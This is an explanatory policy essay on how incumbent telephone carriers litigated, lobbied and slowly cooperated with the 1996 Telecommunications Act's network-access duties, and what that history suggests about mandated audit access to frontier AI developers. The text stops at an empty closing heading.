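# The 1996 US Telecommunications Act as a precedent for mandated audit access to frontier AI models

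## What did the 1996 Act require, and why compare it with AI audits?

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the protected monopolies of local telephone companies and ordered those companies to open their networks to competitors. Congress passed it by wide margins in both houses, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. The companies then spent about a decade contesting what the duty covered, what they could charge and how quickly they had to comply.

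Governments have started to place a comparable duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies must let outside auditors examine their models and records, and the laws often describe that access in general terms, as the 1996 Act did. The audit duties are new, whereas the telephone duty has a thirty-year history.

### Why an entrant needed its rival's help

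In 1996, households almost everywhere in the United States could buy local telephone service from only one company, partly because of the law. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, traces these monopolies to franchises that cities, and later states, granted from the late 1800s. Each franchise gave one company the exclusive right to serve a town and its surroundings, and in return the company had to serve everybody there. AT&T owned most of these local companies until 1984, when an antitrust settlement split them off into seven regional Bell companies. AT&T kept the long-distance business, where rivals such as MCI already competed.

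Repealing the franchises would not have been enough, because the economics of telephone networks favoured established companies. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, give the example of a midwestern city in 1900 with two telephone companies whose networks do not connect, one with 80% of the lines and the other with 20%. Most new customers pick the larger company because it serves most of the people they want to call, and the gap widens until the smaller company fails. Economists call this a network effect. Costs also favoured the larger company. A telephone company has to dig trenches and lay wires before it can serve anyone, but each additional customer then costs very little, so a company with a million customers can undercut one with a thousand.

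The incumbent carriers, the companies that already held the local networks when the Act passed, still took about 94% of local telephone revenue in 2000, according to the Department of Justice's petition in *FCC v. Iowa Utils. Board* (2000). In most areas, one incumbent owned nearly all the loops (the wires that run from a switch to homes and offices), the switches, and the trunks between switches. The Department argued that even the largest challenger could not afford to duplicate this network, and that a challenger with only a partial network would win few customers if they could call only one another. The Department was defending the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) rules, so it had reason to portray the barriers as high. But Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who are much less supportive of those rules, describe the barriers similarly.

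An entrant, meaning a company that used the Act to compete for local customers, had to get wires and connections from the incumbent carrier whose customers it wanted. The incumbent had no obvious reason to help. Congress did offer the Bell companies one reward, permission to sell long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their local markets, but other incumbents didn't need that permission.

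### The duties and the timetable

Section 251 of the Act, available in full on the federal site govinfo, puts light duties on every telephone company and heavier ones on incumbent carriers. Four of the heavier duties accounted for most of the section's effect.

| Duty | What the incumbent carrier had to provide | Qualifying words in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection | A link between the two networks, so that customers of one could call customers of the other | "at least equal in quality" to what the carrier gives itself |
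| Network elements | A lease of separate parts of the network, such as the loop to a home | "nondiscriminatory" access, at any "technically feasible" point |
| Resale | Its retail services at a wholesale discount, for the entrant to sell on | no "unreasonable or discriminatory" conditions |
| Space for equipment | Room on its premises for the entrant's machines | unless "not practical for technical reasons" or for lack of space |

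The FCC's *Local Competition*, a summary of its first rules under the Act, lists three ways to enter the market. An entrant could build a whole network and connect it to the incumbent carrier's, lease pieces of the incumbent's network, or resell the incumbent's service. These required very different amounts of help from the incumbent. Schwartz (1999), then an economist at the Justice Department, thought in *Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance* that an entrant with its own network needed fairly modest cooperation, chiefly the exchange of calls. He pointed out that sharing a network required new technical systems and business arrangements that the incumbent had to help create, with no established norm for what was feasible and how fast.

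Under section 252, an entrant sent the incumbent carrier a request, and the two companies had 135 days to reach a deal themselves, on terms that could depart from section 251. If they failed, either could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate, but only between day 135 and day 160, and the other then had 25 days to respond. The commission had to settle every open issue within nine months of the original request, which left it roughly four months once a company had asked for arbitration.

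Section 252 made it fairly hard to stall an agreement. If a party withheld information, the state commission could decide on the best information it had. Refusing to keep negotiating counted as bad faith, and if the commission failed to act, the FCC took over the case. But the deadlines covered reaching an agreement, not carrying it out. The section required arbitrators only to provide a schedule for that, and it set no deadline for the federal lawsuit that an unhappy party could bring afterwards.

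### The price of a leased line

The Act based the price entrants paid for each leased network element on "the cost" of providing it. The price could include a reasonable profit, but the Act did not say how to measure the cost. In August 1996 the FCC chose a method called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. A state commission estimated what the element would cost with the most efficient technology available at the time and the cheapest network layout, keeping the incumbent carrier's switches where they were. It then added a reasonable share of the overheads common to several elements.

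The Department of Justice gave two examples in which the lease price starts from what the equipment would cost today, regardless of what the incumbent carrier paid for it. In the first, the carrier paid $150 per line for an analogue switch in 1985, but an efficient company could now do the same job with a digital switch for $100 per line, so the lease price starts from $100. In the second, a loop that cost $100 to install in 1985 would now cost $150 because wages have risen, so the lease price starts from $150.

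To turn a purchase price into a yearly rent, the commission also needed figures for depreciation, the return on the money invested and upkeep. For the $100 switch line, using invented figures for the rest, a ten-year life gives $10 of depreciation a year, a 10% return adds $10 in the first year, and maintenance adds $4, so the rent before overheads is $24. If the rule had used the historical cost of $150, the rent would have been $34. The rent would also be $34 at the $100 price if the switch were assumed to last only five years, because depreciation would double to $20. The FCC left asset lives and rates of return largely to the state commissions, so a company that lost the argument over method could, in principle, recover much of the money by arguing over inputs, one state at a time.

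The incumbent carriers objected that TELRIC based prices on a hypothetical network, and that no entrant would build anything it could rent so cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Verizon v. FCC* in May 2002, nearly six years after the FCC adopted the method. On the second, it relied on the entrants' claim, which the incumbents did not contest, that they had invested $55 billion in new facilities from 1996 through 2000. Nuechterlein and Shelanski still hold that compulsory leasing weakened both sides' incentive to invest. The $55 billion figure cannot settle that question, because nobody knows what the entrants would have built if rents had been higher.

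### The words that caused the trouble

Entrants did not have a right to every element they asked for. In drawing up the list, the FCC had to consider whether access to proprietary elements was "necessary" and whether going without an element would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer its service. The second question became known as the impairment test. Section 251 defines neither word. Almost any element helps an entrant somewhat, so a loose reading of "impair" would open nearly the whole network, while a strict one could close most of it. In 1999 the NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, argued for a reading in between, under which an entrant should get an element only if lacking it would "appreciably and adversely affect" the entrant's service, taking into account what the entrant could get elsewhere. This reading is sensible, but it leaves the meaning of "appreciably" open to dispute.

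"Nondiscriminatory" was also hard to apply, because there was no existing access to compare with. The term most naturally means parity, where outsiders receive access as good as the company gives its own staff or affiliates, but an incumbent carrier had never leased a bare loop to itself. In a 2004 ruling that Nuechterlein and Shelanski quote, the Supreme Court called the wholesale market for network elements "something brand new" and noted that access required new systems. The House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology (2026) was still quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's description of the law as "a model of ambiguity or indeed even self-contradiction" when it prepared for a hearing on the Act's anniversary.

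### The same structure in an AI audit

In an AI audit, a third-party auditor independent of the developer checks the developer's safety claims or its compliance with a law. Audit access is what the auditor may see, test, copy and ask, and it can include access to models, documents, internal systems and staff. Illinois, for example, now has a law on such audits.

The 1996 Act required incumbent carriers to let outsiders into something they controlled, on terms they could influence, and mandated audits would put AI developers in a similar position. The purposes differ, since entrants leased telephone lines to sell a service, while auditors want to find out whether something is true. But in both cases the company controls the practical details of access. Incumbent carriers ran the software and staff processes that handled entrants' orders, and they employed the technicians who made the connections.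 An AI developer knows which model versions and records exist, sets up the auditor's accounts, and decides which employees have time for questions. Although a legislature can grant access in a sentence, the company provides it through many small steps, few of which outsiders can check.

The incumbent carrier could lose customers by cooperating, and an AI developer could lose a trade secret, miss a launch date or damage its reputation for safety. A company can formally accept a duty while delay, poor service or disputes reduce its effect, whether or not anyone intends that. "Slow cooperation" is a convenient name for this pattern. A law that gave auditors the documents "necessary" for their work would also raise the question, familiar from the 1996 Act, of who decides what is necessary.

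### Who has compared the Act with AI policy

The Act's thirtieth anniversary prompted a few essays that apply it to AI. *Governing the AI Transition* (Wheeler, 2026), written for Brookings by a former FCC chairman, comes closest to discussing audits. It proposes two steps under an expert agency. The first would make essential inputs, such as computing power and the models themselves, available on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The second would govern the effects, and it lists "safety evaluation and auditing" alongside civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust. Wheeler insists on this order because nobody can audit a system without being able to see or test it.

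The order of Wheeler's steps looks doubtful for audits. The access in the first step serves companies that want to build products on a model, and they mainly need to send it queries at a fair price. An auditor may need training records, incident logs or an hour with the engineer in charge, and opening the market to every application developer would provide none of these. A legislature could give auditors access without opening the market.

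Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997 and oversaw its first rules under the Act, wants a new agency too. His chapter in Jamison's edited volume gives nine reasons for an Artificial Intelligence Commission, including job losses, competition with China and the danger of AI that escapes human control. Hundt (2026), in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*, adds that a law resembling the 1996 Act "in scope and mandate" would benefit AI companies, which need predictable rules to plan. Neither piece discusses audits. Hundt is also defending his own record. He stresses that by May 1997 the FCC had finished the work the Act demanded, but he says much less about how the telephone companies behaved once the rules existed. Jamison draws the opposite lesson and expects an AI agency to write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry.

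Nuechterlein and Shelanski also worked at the FCC in the years after the Act, and Nuechterlein's name is on the 2000 petition that defended TELRIC. About 25 years later, they judge that the leasing rules caused heavy litigation and uncertainty and did very little for competition, which came from mobile and cable companies with their own networks. They do consider one mandate a clear success, the rule that lets customers keep their phone number when they switch companies. Their cautions are about proposals to make large technology firms share data or connect with rivals. They mention AI only in passing and do not mention audits.

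Only some of that caution applies to an audit duty. The fact that competition arrived from elsewhere is a strong objection to a rule meant to create competition, but an audit duty has a different aim. The litigation and uncertainty are more worrying because they came from forcing a company to open something it controlled, which an audit law would also do.

Lawrence wrote *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* for a 2024 symposium while he was policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He discusses competition and security, and calls telephony a "highly imperfect analogy". One of his examples is closer to auditing than leasing is, although he does not apply it to audits. The three big American mobile companies together receive thousands of law-enforcement requests a day, which they handle through dedicated service centres.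 The statutes behind those requests specify what information an agency may demand, what procedure it must follow and what legal showing it must make.

Wheeler links access to auditing, and Nuechterlein and Shelanski warn about cost, but none of these writers uses the telephone companies' conduct as evidence of how AI developers will treat an auditor with a legal right of access. Whether the companies' record of delay and dispute applies to audits depends on whether AI developers have similar reasons and means to resist.

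## How did the carriers fight the access rules in court and in politics?

The Bell companies backed the 1996 Act because it offered them a way out of the ban on long-distance service imposed in the 1984 break-up. The FCC issued its rules for opening the local networks on 8 August 1996. Fifty days later, a federal appeals court suspended those rules at the request of incumbent carriers and state utility commissions.

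In litigation that lasted almost ten years, the carriers challenged both the price at which they had to lease network elements to entrants and which elements they had to lease. The main rulings, and the federal rules in force after each, were as follows.

| Date | Court | Result | Federal rules in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1996 | Eighth Circuit | Carriers win a suspension of the pricing rules | Element list only |
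| 18 July 1997 | Eighth Circuit | Carriers and states defeat the pricing rules; most of the element list survives | Element list only |
| 25 January 1999 | Supreme Court | FCC regains its power over pricing; carriers defeat the element list | Pricing method; no element list until the FCC writes a second one in November 1999 |
| 18 July 2000 | Eighth Circuit | Carriers defeat the pricing method itself | Pricing method (the court delays its own ruling) and second list |
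| 13 May 2002 | Supreme Court | FCC wins on the pricing method | Pricing method and second list |
| 24 May 2002 | D.C. Circuit | Carriers defeat the second list | Pricing method; second list for the time being |
| 2 March 2004 | D.C. Circuit | Carriers defeat much of the third list | Pricing method; third list for at least 60 days, then a temporary freeze |
| 16 June 2006 | D.C. Circuit | FCC wins on the fourth list | Pricing method and fourth list |

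### Who could set the price

GTE, the largest incumbent carrier outside the Bell group, and Southern New England Telephone first asked the FCC to suspend the rules, arguing, among other things, that they would stifle negotiation with entrants. The FCC refused in September 1996. By then incumbent carriers and state commissions across the country had gone to court, and their cases ended up together in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest.

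In *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), the Eighth Circuit narrowed its initial general suspension to the pricing rules and the "pick and choose" rule, which let an entrant take any single term from another entrant's agreement without accepting the rest. The other rules took effect, including the element list. In December the FCC rejected another request for delay, from a coalition of rural telephone companies.

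The Eighth Circuit gave its full decision the following summer, in *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997). It ruled that the FCC had no authority to set a pricing method for local service, and did not consider whether the FCC's prices were too low. The court reasoned that the Communications Act of 1934 denied the agency authority over charges for calls within a state, and that the 1996 Act directed state commissions to "establish any rates" for network elements. The FCC argued that it would only choose the method, and the states would work out the actual prices. The judges rejected this argument because Congress had explicitly given the FCC power over local cable television rates, and could have done the same for telephone service if it had wanted to. State commissions therefore went on setting prices in their own way, although many chose a method close to the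 FCC's.

In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision by five votes to three. Justice Scalia's majority held that a state still establishes a rate when it applies a federal method to local facts. The Court also restored the "pick and choose" rule. By then, no federal pricing rule had been in effect for two years and three months.

The carriers could still challenge the pricing method, TELRIC, because no court had yet decided whether it was lawful. In Verizon's press release on the ruling, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Blanket Unbundling Rules*, William Barr, who had argued the incumbents' case on network elements, promised to "vigorously contest" TELRIC and said that they expected to win. They won at first, when the Eighth Circuit rejected the method in July 2000 because it started from a hypothetical network. The entrants' side, represented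 by AT&T, WorldCom, Sprint and the Competitive Telecommunications Association, then filed a *Motion for a Partial Stay of the Mandate* (2000), which argued for preserving the status quo during an appeal. The court agreed that September.

The Supreme Court upheld TELRIC in May 2002. It rejected the carriers' claim that "cost" in the statute could only mean what an incumbent had paid in the past, and held that they had not shown the FCC's choice was unreasonable. In August, in *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), the Eighth Circuit withdrew its contrary ruling.

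The carriers lost the pricing dispute, but for much of it, new competitors whose business plans relied on leased lines could not know which pricing method would apply the next year.

### Four attempts to define "impair"

The dispute over the element list lasted longer, and much of it turned on the impairment test, whose key word Congress had left undefined.

The FCC's 1996 definition was very generous to entrants. Lack of an element impaired an entrant if it lowered the quality of the entrant's service or raised its cost, compared with using other parts of the incumbent's network. On that basis the FCC listed seven elements:

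- the loop
- the device that connects the loop to the wiring in a building
- switching
- transmission between switches
- signalling and its databases
- the ordering systems
- operator services and directory assistance

The Eighth Circuit accepted the list in 1997, but the Supreme Court threw it out in 1999 by seven votes to one.

The Supreme Court faulted the FCC for refusing to consider whether an entrant could build the element itself or get it elsewhere, and for treating any increase in cost, however small, as an impairment. Scalia gave the example of an entrant whose yearly profit falls from 100% of its investment to 99%. He wrote that this might have reduced the entrant's ability to earn money, but not its ability to provide the service. The Court reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to include the test if it had wanted to open the whole network.

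Justice David Souter, the one dissenter on this point, thought that the FCC's reading of "impair" was within the word's ordinary range. He wrote that a man changing a light bulb can reasonably say that the lack of a stepladder impairs him, even though he could stand on a chair. Scalia answered that a better comparison was a man who can already reach the bulb from his ladder by stretching, but wants a ladder half an inch taller. The justices were using these comparisons to argue about a whole industry's access rights because the statute contained nothing better to argue from. Souter would have left the choice to the FCC under the doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned, that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

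The FCC tried again in November 1999. Under its new test, the lack of an element had to "materially" diminish an entrant's ability to provide its service, after taking into account alternatives from outside the incumbent carrier's network. The list of required elements hardly shrank. It lost operator services, directory assistance and some switches in the densest city areas, but gained several items, including unused optical fibre. In a separate order the FCC also required "line sharing", which let an entrant sell broadband over the high frequencies of a copper loop while the incumbent kept using the low frequencies for telephone calls.

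The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent both orders back in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002). The judges acknowledged that the FCC's task was hard because Congress had given "no detail as to either the kind or degree of impairment", but they thought that adding "materially" did little. For instance, the FCC had counted the fact that one switch for 20,000 lines costs less than four switches for 5,000 lines each, but a newcomer to almost any industry has higher costs per customer at the start. The judges wanted the FCC to look for costs with some link to natural monopoly, where a second network would be wasteful.

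The incumbents also objected that the list of elements they had to lease to competitors was nearly the same nationwide. The FCC had found that at least three competitors provided transmission between switches in 47 of the 50 largest areas, yet incumbents had to lease that element everywhere. In requiring line sharing, the FCC had ignored cable companies, which by mid-2001 had 54% of high-speed lines, against 28% for the main type of broadband over telephone wires.

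The Supreme Court had upheld TELRIC eleven days before this decision, partly because entrants had invested in new facilities. The D.C. Circuit gave similar evidence almost no weight, so the FCC could infer little from a victory in one court about its chances in the next.

### The third and fourth lists

Under the FCC's third set of rules, issued in August 2003, a competitor was impaired if the lack of an element was likely to make entry into a market "uneconomic". To meet the demand for local detail, the FCC presumed impairment nationwide for some elements, most importantly the switches serving homes and small businesses, and asked state commissions to find the exceptions within nine months. A state had to end compulsory leasing of switches in any market where three competitors used their own, but it had almost complete freedom to define a market.

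The Bell companies petitioned the D.C. Circuit without waiting for an ordinary appeal. Verizon filed one petition, and the other three companies filed another jointly with their trade association. According to the FCC's response, both petitions asked the court to enforce its 2002 ruling directly, on the ground that the FCC had violated it.

The court dismissed those petitions as moot only because it was giving the carriers most of what they wanted through its ordinary review of the rules. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), it held that a federal agency may not hand its decisions to an outside body, even a state government, unless Congress has authorised it. The court did not think the national finding on switches could stand without the state exceptions.

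That finding depended on a manual procedure called the "hot cut". When an entrant with its own switch wins a customer, the incumbent's technician has to disconnect the customer's loop from the incumbent's switch, rewire it to the entrant's, and transfer the phone number at the same time. The FCC feared that incumbents could not do this fast enough in large numbers. But when Bell companies applied to sell long-distance service, it had repeatedly found their hot cuts good enough. The carriers could also cite the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, who had dissented from part of the 2003 rules.

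The new definition did little better in court. The judges called it an improvement but asked whether entry had to be uneconomic for any entrant, an average one or the most efficient one. They delayed their ruling's effect for at least 60 days, which they said was long enough given the FCC's "failure, after eight years, to develop lawful unbundling rules".

State commissions and others asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The FCC and the Justice Department did not join them, and the department filed a brief opposing review. The Court declined to hear the case. Meanwhile, the FCC ordered incumbents to continue existing leases on the same terms while it wrote a fourth set of rules, and the carriers returned to the D.C. Circuit to challenge that order too.

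The FCC released the fourth set of rules in February 2005. It now considered whether a "reasonably efficient" entrant could compete without the element, which answered the court's question about which entrants it meant. It also replaced much of the case-by-case judgment with numerical thresholds. Entrants lost the right to lease a transmission line that can carry 24 calls at once if the telephone exchange at each end had either at least four competitors with their own fibre connections or at least 38,000 business lines. The FCC set other thresholds for larger lines and for loops to business customers.

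Entrants lost the right to lease switches to serve homes and small businesses. They had twelve months to move their existing customers, during which they paid a dollar a month more for the usual package of loop, switch and transmission.

For the high-capacity lines that remained available, the FCC also required the incumbent to provide a line as soon as an entrant certified that the line met the test. The incumbent could challenge the certification only afterwards. Delay therefore hurt the incumbent, because the entrant already had the line during the dispute.

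Both sides sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the rules against both challenges in *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), calling the dispute a decade-long "tug-of-war."

### How long the list stayed unsettled

The Act gave the FCC six months to write its rules. The FCC issued its first list in August 1996, but the decision upholding its fourth list came in June 2006, nine years and ten months later and ten years and four months after Clinton signed the Act. The FCC had released that fourth list eight and a half years after the first, so entrants waited at least that long for a list that would last.

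These figures understate how secure access was for some elements and overstate it for others. The ordinary copper loop to a home was on all four lists, so an entrant that leased only loops faced little risk except during the gap in 1999. Every list before 2005 also included switches in some form, but courts struck down each of those lists. Entrants leased switches for years under these rules, signed up customers and then had to move them. A company that had invested in its own switch would have been safer, although it would have depended more on hot cuts.

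The rules also became very long. R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, puts the FCC's three main orders of 1996, 1999 and 2003 at 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. It also quotes a telecommunications lawyer who told *The New York Times* after the 2003 order that "every word will be challenged" and that the work would pay for his children's college. R Street blames Congress for leaving the FCC too much discretion. The uncertainty did begin with Congress, but the page count doesn't prove R Street's claim, since a detailed rule can be easier to follow than a short one, and the FCC wrote much of the detail in answer to the courts.

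### Were the lawsuits just a way to delay?

The carriers used judicial review for its intended purpose, repeatedly showing in court that the FCC had exceeded the law. They also had a motive to obstruct the access rules, since they earned more from every customer they kept than from a loop leased at TELRIC rates. But they won all or part of six of the eight rulings in the table. Three successive decisions on the element list went their way, and no higher court reversed any of them. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit criticised the FCC for an "apparent unwillingness to adhere to prior judicial rulings".

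State commissions also joined the first lawsuits because they wanted to keep control of local prices. Entrants challenged the 2003 and 2005 rules for giving them too little access.

The FCC deserves some of the blame, though perhaps less than the court gave it. In 1996 it misread the Act's requirement of access at any "technically feasible" point to mean that incumbents had to provide access to every element they feasibly could. The phrase only determined where in the network access had to happen. After 1999, the FCC also kept its lists of required elements long, even though the Supreme Court had asked for a real limit.

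The FCC's error in handing decisions to the states was more forgivable. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), a Harvard law professor who worked on the 2004 case as a law clerk recalls that the Act neither allowed nor prohibited this, and that the earlier cases seemed to him "a confusing mess". He credits Stephen Williams, the judge who wrote both D.C. Circuit decisions against the FCC, with bringing order to those cases.

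The carriers' lawsuits helped them by causing delay, whether or not they won. Their challenge to TELRIC failed, but it kept the federal pricing method out of force for more than two years and in doubt for another three. Their challenges to the element list succeeded, so they gained from both the delay and the rulings. The court record can't show which they wanted more, but a regulator doesn't need to know, because even a good-faith challenge causes delay. If a law gives AI auditors access to whatever is "necessary" without specifying further, a developer could sincerely dispute the regulator's reading, have a fair chance of winning, and keep the auditor waiting in the meantime, and bad faith would make the delay worse.

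### SBC's attack on the Act itself

In most of these cases the carriers claimed that the FCC had misread the Act. SBC, the Bell company for Texas and some neighbouring states, instead argued that part of the Act was unconstitutional. In July 1997, soon after the FCC rejected its application to sell long-distance service in Oklahoma, SBC sued in federal court in Texas to overturn section 271, the long-distance condition.

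In *SBC v. FCC*, SBC argued that the condition violated the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. The argument had some basis, because the Act identified the Bell companies by name, and other incumbent carriers, even one as large as GTE, did not have to meet the condition. On 31 December 1997 the trial judge agreed with SBC. He later put his decision on hold, so the condition stayed in force during the appeal.

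The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed him in September 1998 by two votes to one. The majority did not regard the condition as a punishment. In its view, the condition dealt with a real problem, the Bell companies' control of local networks, and replaced an outright ban with one that a company could escape. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1999, a week before it ruled on the element list.

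This is the best evidence that a carrier accepted the Act's bargain and then tried to keep only the part that benefited it. If SBC had won, it could have sold long-distance service without first proving that its local market was open. It would still have had to lease network elements, but it would have lost its main commercial reason to do so well.

### The fight in Congress

The Bell companies also tried to change the law, mainly through the Internet Freedom and Broadband Deployment Act, better known as the Tauzin-Dingell bill after its sponsors, Republican Billy Tauzin and Democrat John Dingell. The bill would have let Bell companies carry high-speed data over long distances without meeting the long-distance condition, and would have reduced their duty to lease the parts of their networks that carried broadband. Supporters said the companies would not build faster networks if they had to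 share them with rivals. Opponents replied that voice and data travel over the same wires, so an exemption for data would soon make the rule meaningless.

AT&T, WorldCom and smaller entrants lobbied hard against the bill, partly through a coalition called Voices for Choices. The long-distance companies wanted cheap access to local customers and also wanted to keep the Bell companies out of the long-distance market for as long as possible. The House passed the bill in February 2002 by 273 votes to 157, but it died in the Senate, where Ernest Hollings, who chaired the committee responsible for it, firmly opposed it.

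The Bell companies got part of what they wanted despite their defeat in Congress. Three months after the House vote, the D.C. Circuit struck down line sharing. In 2003 the FCC exempted most new fibre lines to homes from compulsory leasing because it feared that sharing would discourage companies from building them. The D.C. Circuit rejected the entrants' challenge to that exemption in 2004. The carriers could take the same argument about investment to the FCC and the courts without needing a Senate majority.

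### Campaign money and the price of a loop

State commissions set the actual prices, so both sides had a reason to seek influence in state capitals. *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?* (de Figueiredo and Edwards, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether this worked.

Commissions were supposed to base the price an entrant paid for a loop on cost, but in Little Rock the price changed far more in four years than the cost of a copper wire does. The monthly price there rose from $14.00 in 1998 to $18.75 in 2000, then fell to $11.86 in 2002. Prices also varied widely between cities. At the end of 2002, an entrant paid $12.14 a month for a loop in Houston, $7.70 in Manhattan and less than $3 in downtown Chicago.

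To test a political explanation, de Figueiredo and Edwards collected records of more than 53,000 campaign contributions by telecommunications interests to candidates for state legislatures between 1995 and 2002. The contributions came from over 1,000 contributors and totaled more than $22 million. For each state and two-year election cycle, the researchers calculated the shares given by entrants, including AT&T and MCI, and by incumbents, and compared them with the monthly price of a loop in the state's densest zone at the end of the cycle. The data covered the 48 contiguous states over three cycles, with 133 usable observations.

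Legislators do not set loop prices, so contributions to them could affect those prices only indirectly. The paper assumes that a legislature has some control over its utility commission through budgets, appointments, procedures and hearings, and that a contributor can therefore influence the commission through the legislature.

They find no effect of contributions on prices in their simplest model, which pools all states and cycles, but they do find one when they compare each state with itself over time and remove national trends. There is good reason to prefer the second model, because in some states the incumbent carrier had decades of close relations with politicians, which could affect both who gave money and what the commission decided. Comparing Texas in 2002 with Texas in 1998 removes the effect of any such difference between states that stays constant.

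In this version, the authors estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in the entrants' share of contributions lowers the loop price by about 4% of its average, or roughly 60 cents a month per loop. A more typical swing of about 23 points goes with a fall of $1.40. Only contributions from the current election cycle seem to matter, since those from the previous cycle have no clear effect. The authors take this as a sign that companies gave to influence upcoming decisions.

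The price may have influenced the contributions, or something else may have influenced both. For example, entrants might give more in states where they already expected the commission to cut prices, because they planned to enter those states. De Figueiredo and Edwards tested whether past prices predicted later contributions and found that they did not. They also re-estimated the effect using only whether the entrants' share of contributions was in the lowest, middle or highest third of the sample, and got a similar answer. This second check is fairly weak, because whatever led entrants to give more would also move a state into a higher third.

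In their last test, De Figueiredo and Edwards check whether factors missing from their model could explain the result. They calculate that those factors would have to account for more than five times as much of the variation in contributions as the factors in the model do, which they consider very unlikely. They kept this conclusion in the version published in an economics journal (De Figueiredo and Edwards, 2007).

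The test does not fully rule out the possibility that entrants give money where they already expect favorable outcomes, since expectations are hard to measure and can change from one election to the next. Still, an effect of this size is believable. It would not decide whether a state opened its market, but across thousands of loops it could affect an entrant's profits. *The Market for Legislative Influence over Regulatory Policy*, another study of contributions to state legislators, is consistent with this. It finds that telecommunications companies responded to their rivals' contributions with contributions of their own.

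De Figueiredo and Edwards warn against assuming that money has the same effect at the federal level, where the public watches more closely. Their study measures the balance of money between the two sides, so it does not show that the incumbents simply bought the prices they wanted. In some states and years the entrants gave more and got cheaper loops. They could compete this way because AT&T and MCI, two of the largest companies in the industry, also wanted low prices. An auditor seeking access to an AI developer's models has no obvious ally with that kind of money.

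## How did slow cooperation hold up entrants?

Entrants were already ordering network elements while the courts decided which ones they could lease. Every order went through the incumbent carrier's software and staff processes for taking orders, filling them and repairing lines. A failure at almost any step could keep a customer with the incumbent or give the customer a poor first impression of the entrant.

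### One customer's switch

Suppose that in early 2000 a household in Queens wanted to switch its telephone service from Bell Atlantic, the Bell company for New York (which became Verizon later that year), to an entrant.

Long before the household called, the entrant had to reach an agreement with Bell Atlantic and, if it owned a switch, get space for its equipment in the building where the household's loop ended. An entrant could avoid the wait for space by leasing the loop, switching and transmission as one package. The FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000), a settlement with the company, describes this package as the entrants' main way of serving homes and small businesses in New York.

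When a household called an entrant, the salesperson had to look up the household's existing service in Bell Atlantic's records, and the customer waited on the phone if the records were slow to load. Bell Atlantic's *New York State Carrier-to-Carrier Guidelines Performance Standards and Reports* (2000) lists what the state measured at this stage, including how fast the connection responded, how often it was available and how soon entrants heard about an outage.

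The entrant then sent an electronic order. Ideally Bell Atlantic's computers processed it automatically, but employees had to handle some orders. MCI WorldCom (1999), a long-distance company that was also an entrant, warned the FCC in October 1999 that too many New York orders needed this manual work and that rising volumes would overwhelm the staff. Bell Atlantic rejected any order that contained an error, and the entrant had to send a corrected version.

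The household's service then had to be moved to the entrant. If the entrant had its own switch, technicians had to move the line to it by hand, which was called a hot cut. If the two companies got the timing wrong, the household lost its dial tone and would probably blame the entrant. If the entrant leased the full package, the wires could stay where they were.

The entrant relied on electronic notices from Bell Atlantic to track its order. Bell Atlantic had to acknowledge the order, then either confirm it with a date or reject it. After the work, it had to send one notice that the line was ready and another that its billing records had changed. Without the acknowledgement, an entrant could not tell whether Bell Atlantic had received its order. If it billed the household before the billing notice arrived, Bell Atlantic might bill the household too.

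The entrant still depended on Bell Atlantic after a household switched, because Bell Atlantic owned the wire. If the line went dead, the household called the entrant, which had to report the fault to Bell Atlantic and wait for a repair.

Regulators could not easily judge the notices by parity, since Bell Atlantic sent nothing similar to its own sales staff. For functions with no such equivalent, the FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999) applies the looser standard of whether the carrier's performance gives an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete". That standard leaves room to argue about how many late notices are acceptable.

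### What entrants and carriers told the GAO

In January 2000, almost four years after the Act, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *Telecommunications Development of Competition in Local Telephone Markets*. For the report, GAO interviewed entrants, incumbents and regulators in California, Illinois, New York, South Carolina and Texas, and surveyed all 50 state commissions.

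Some entrants told the GAO that negotiating an agreement could take significant time and delay their entry, and some said the same about getting space for equipment. Entrants also wanted regulators to enforce the law better. Problems with ordering appeared to have a technical cause, based on the GAO's discussions with entrants, incumbents and FCC staff. The incumbents had designed their systems for their own employees, and opening them to outsiders was difficult.

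The incumbents answered that they had spent money on opening their networks, signed agreements and let entrants install equipment in their buildings. In an earlier statement about its New York application, Bell Atlantic said it had needed more than 500 employees to develop the systems for competitors in that state. In *Testimony of John Thorne* (2010), Thorne, a Verizon lawyer, put the cost of special ordering systems under the Act at billions of dollars.

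The two accounts are compatible. An entrant could have lost a year of sales before it signed an agreement, and a company can spend heavily on a system that still fails when orders increase. By the GAO's figures, entrants had about 3% of traditional local service at the end of 1998, although the number of lines they served had roughly tripled that year. Delay could explain the low share, but so could the short time since the Act and the entrants' preference for profitable business customers in cities.

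### The missing orders in New York

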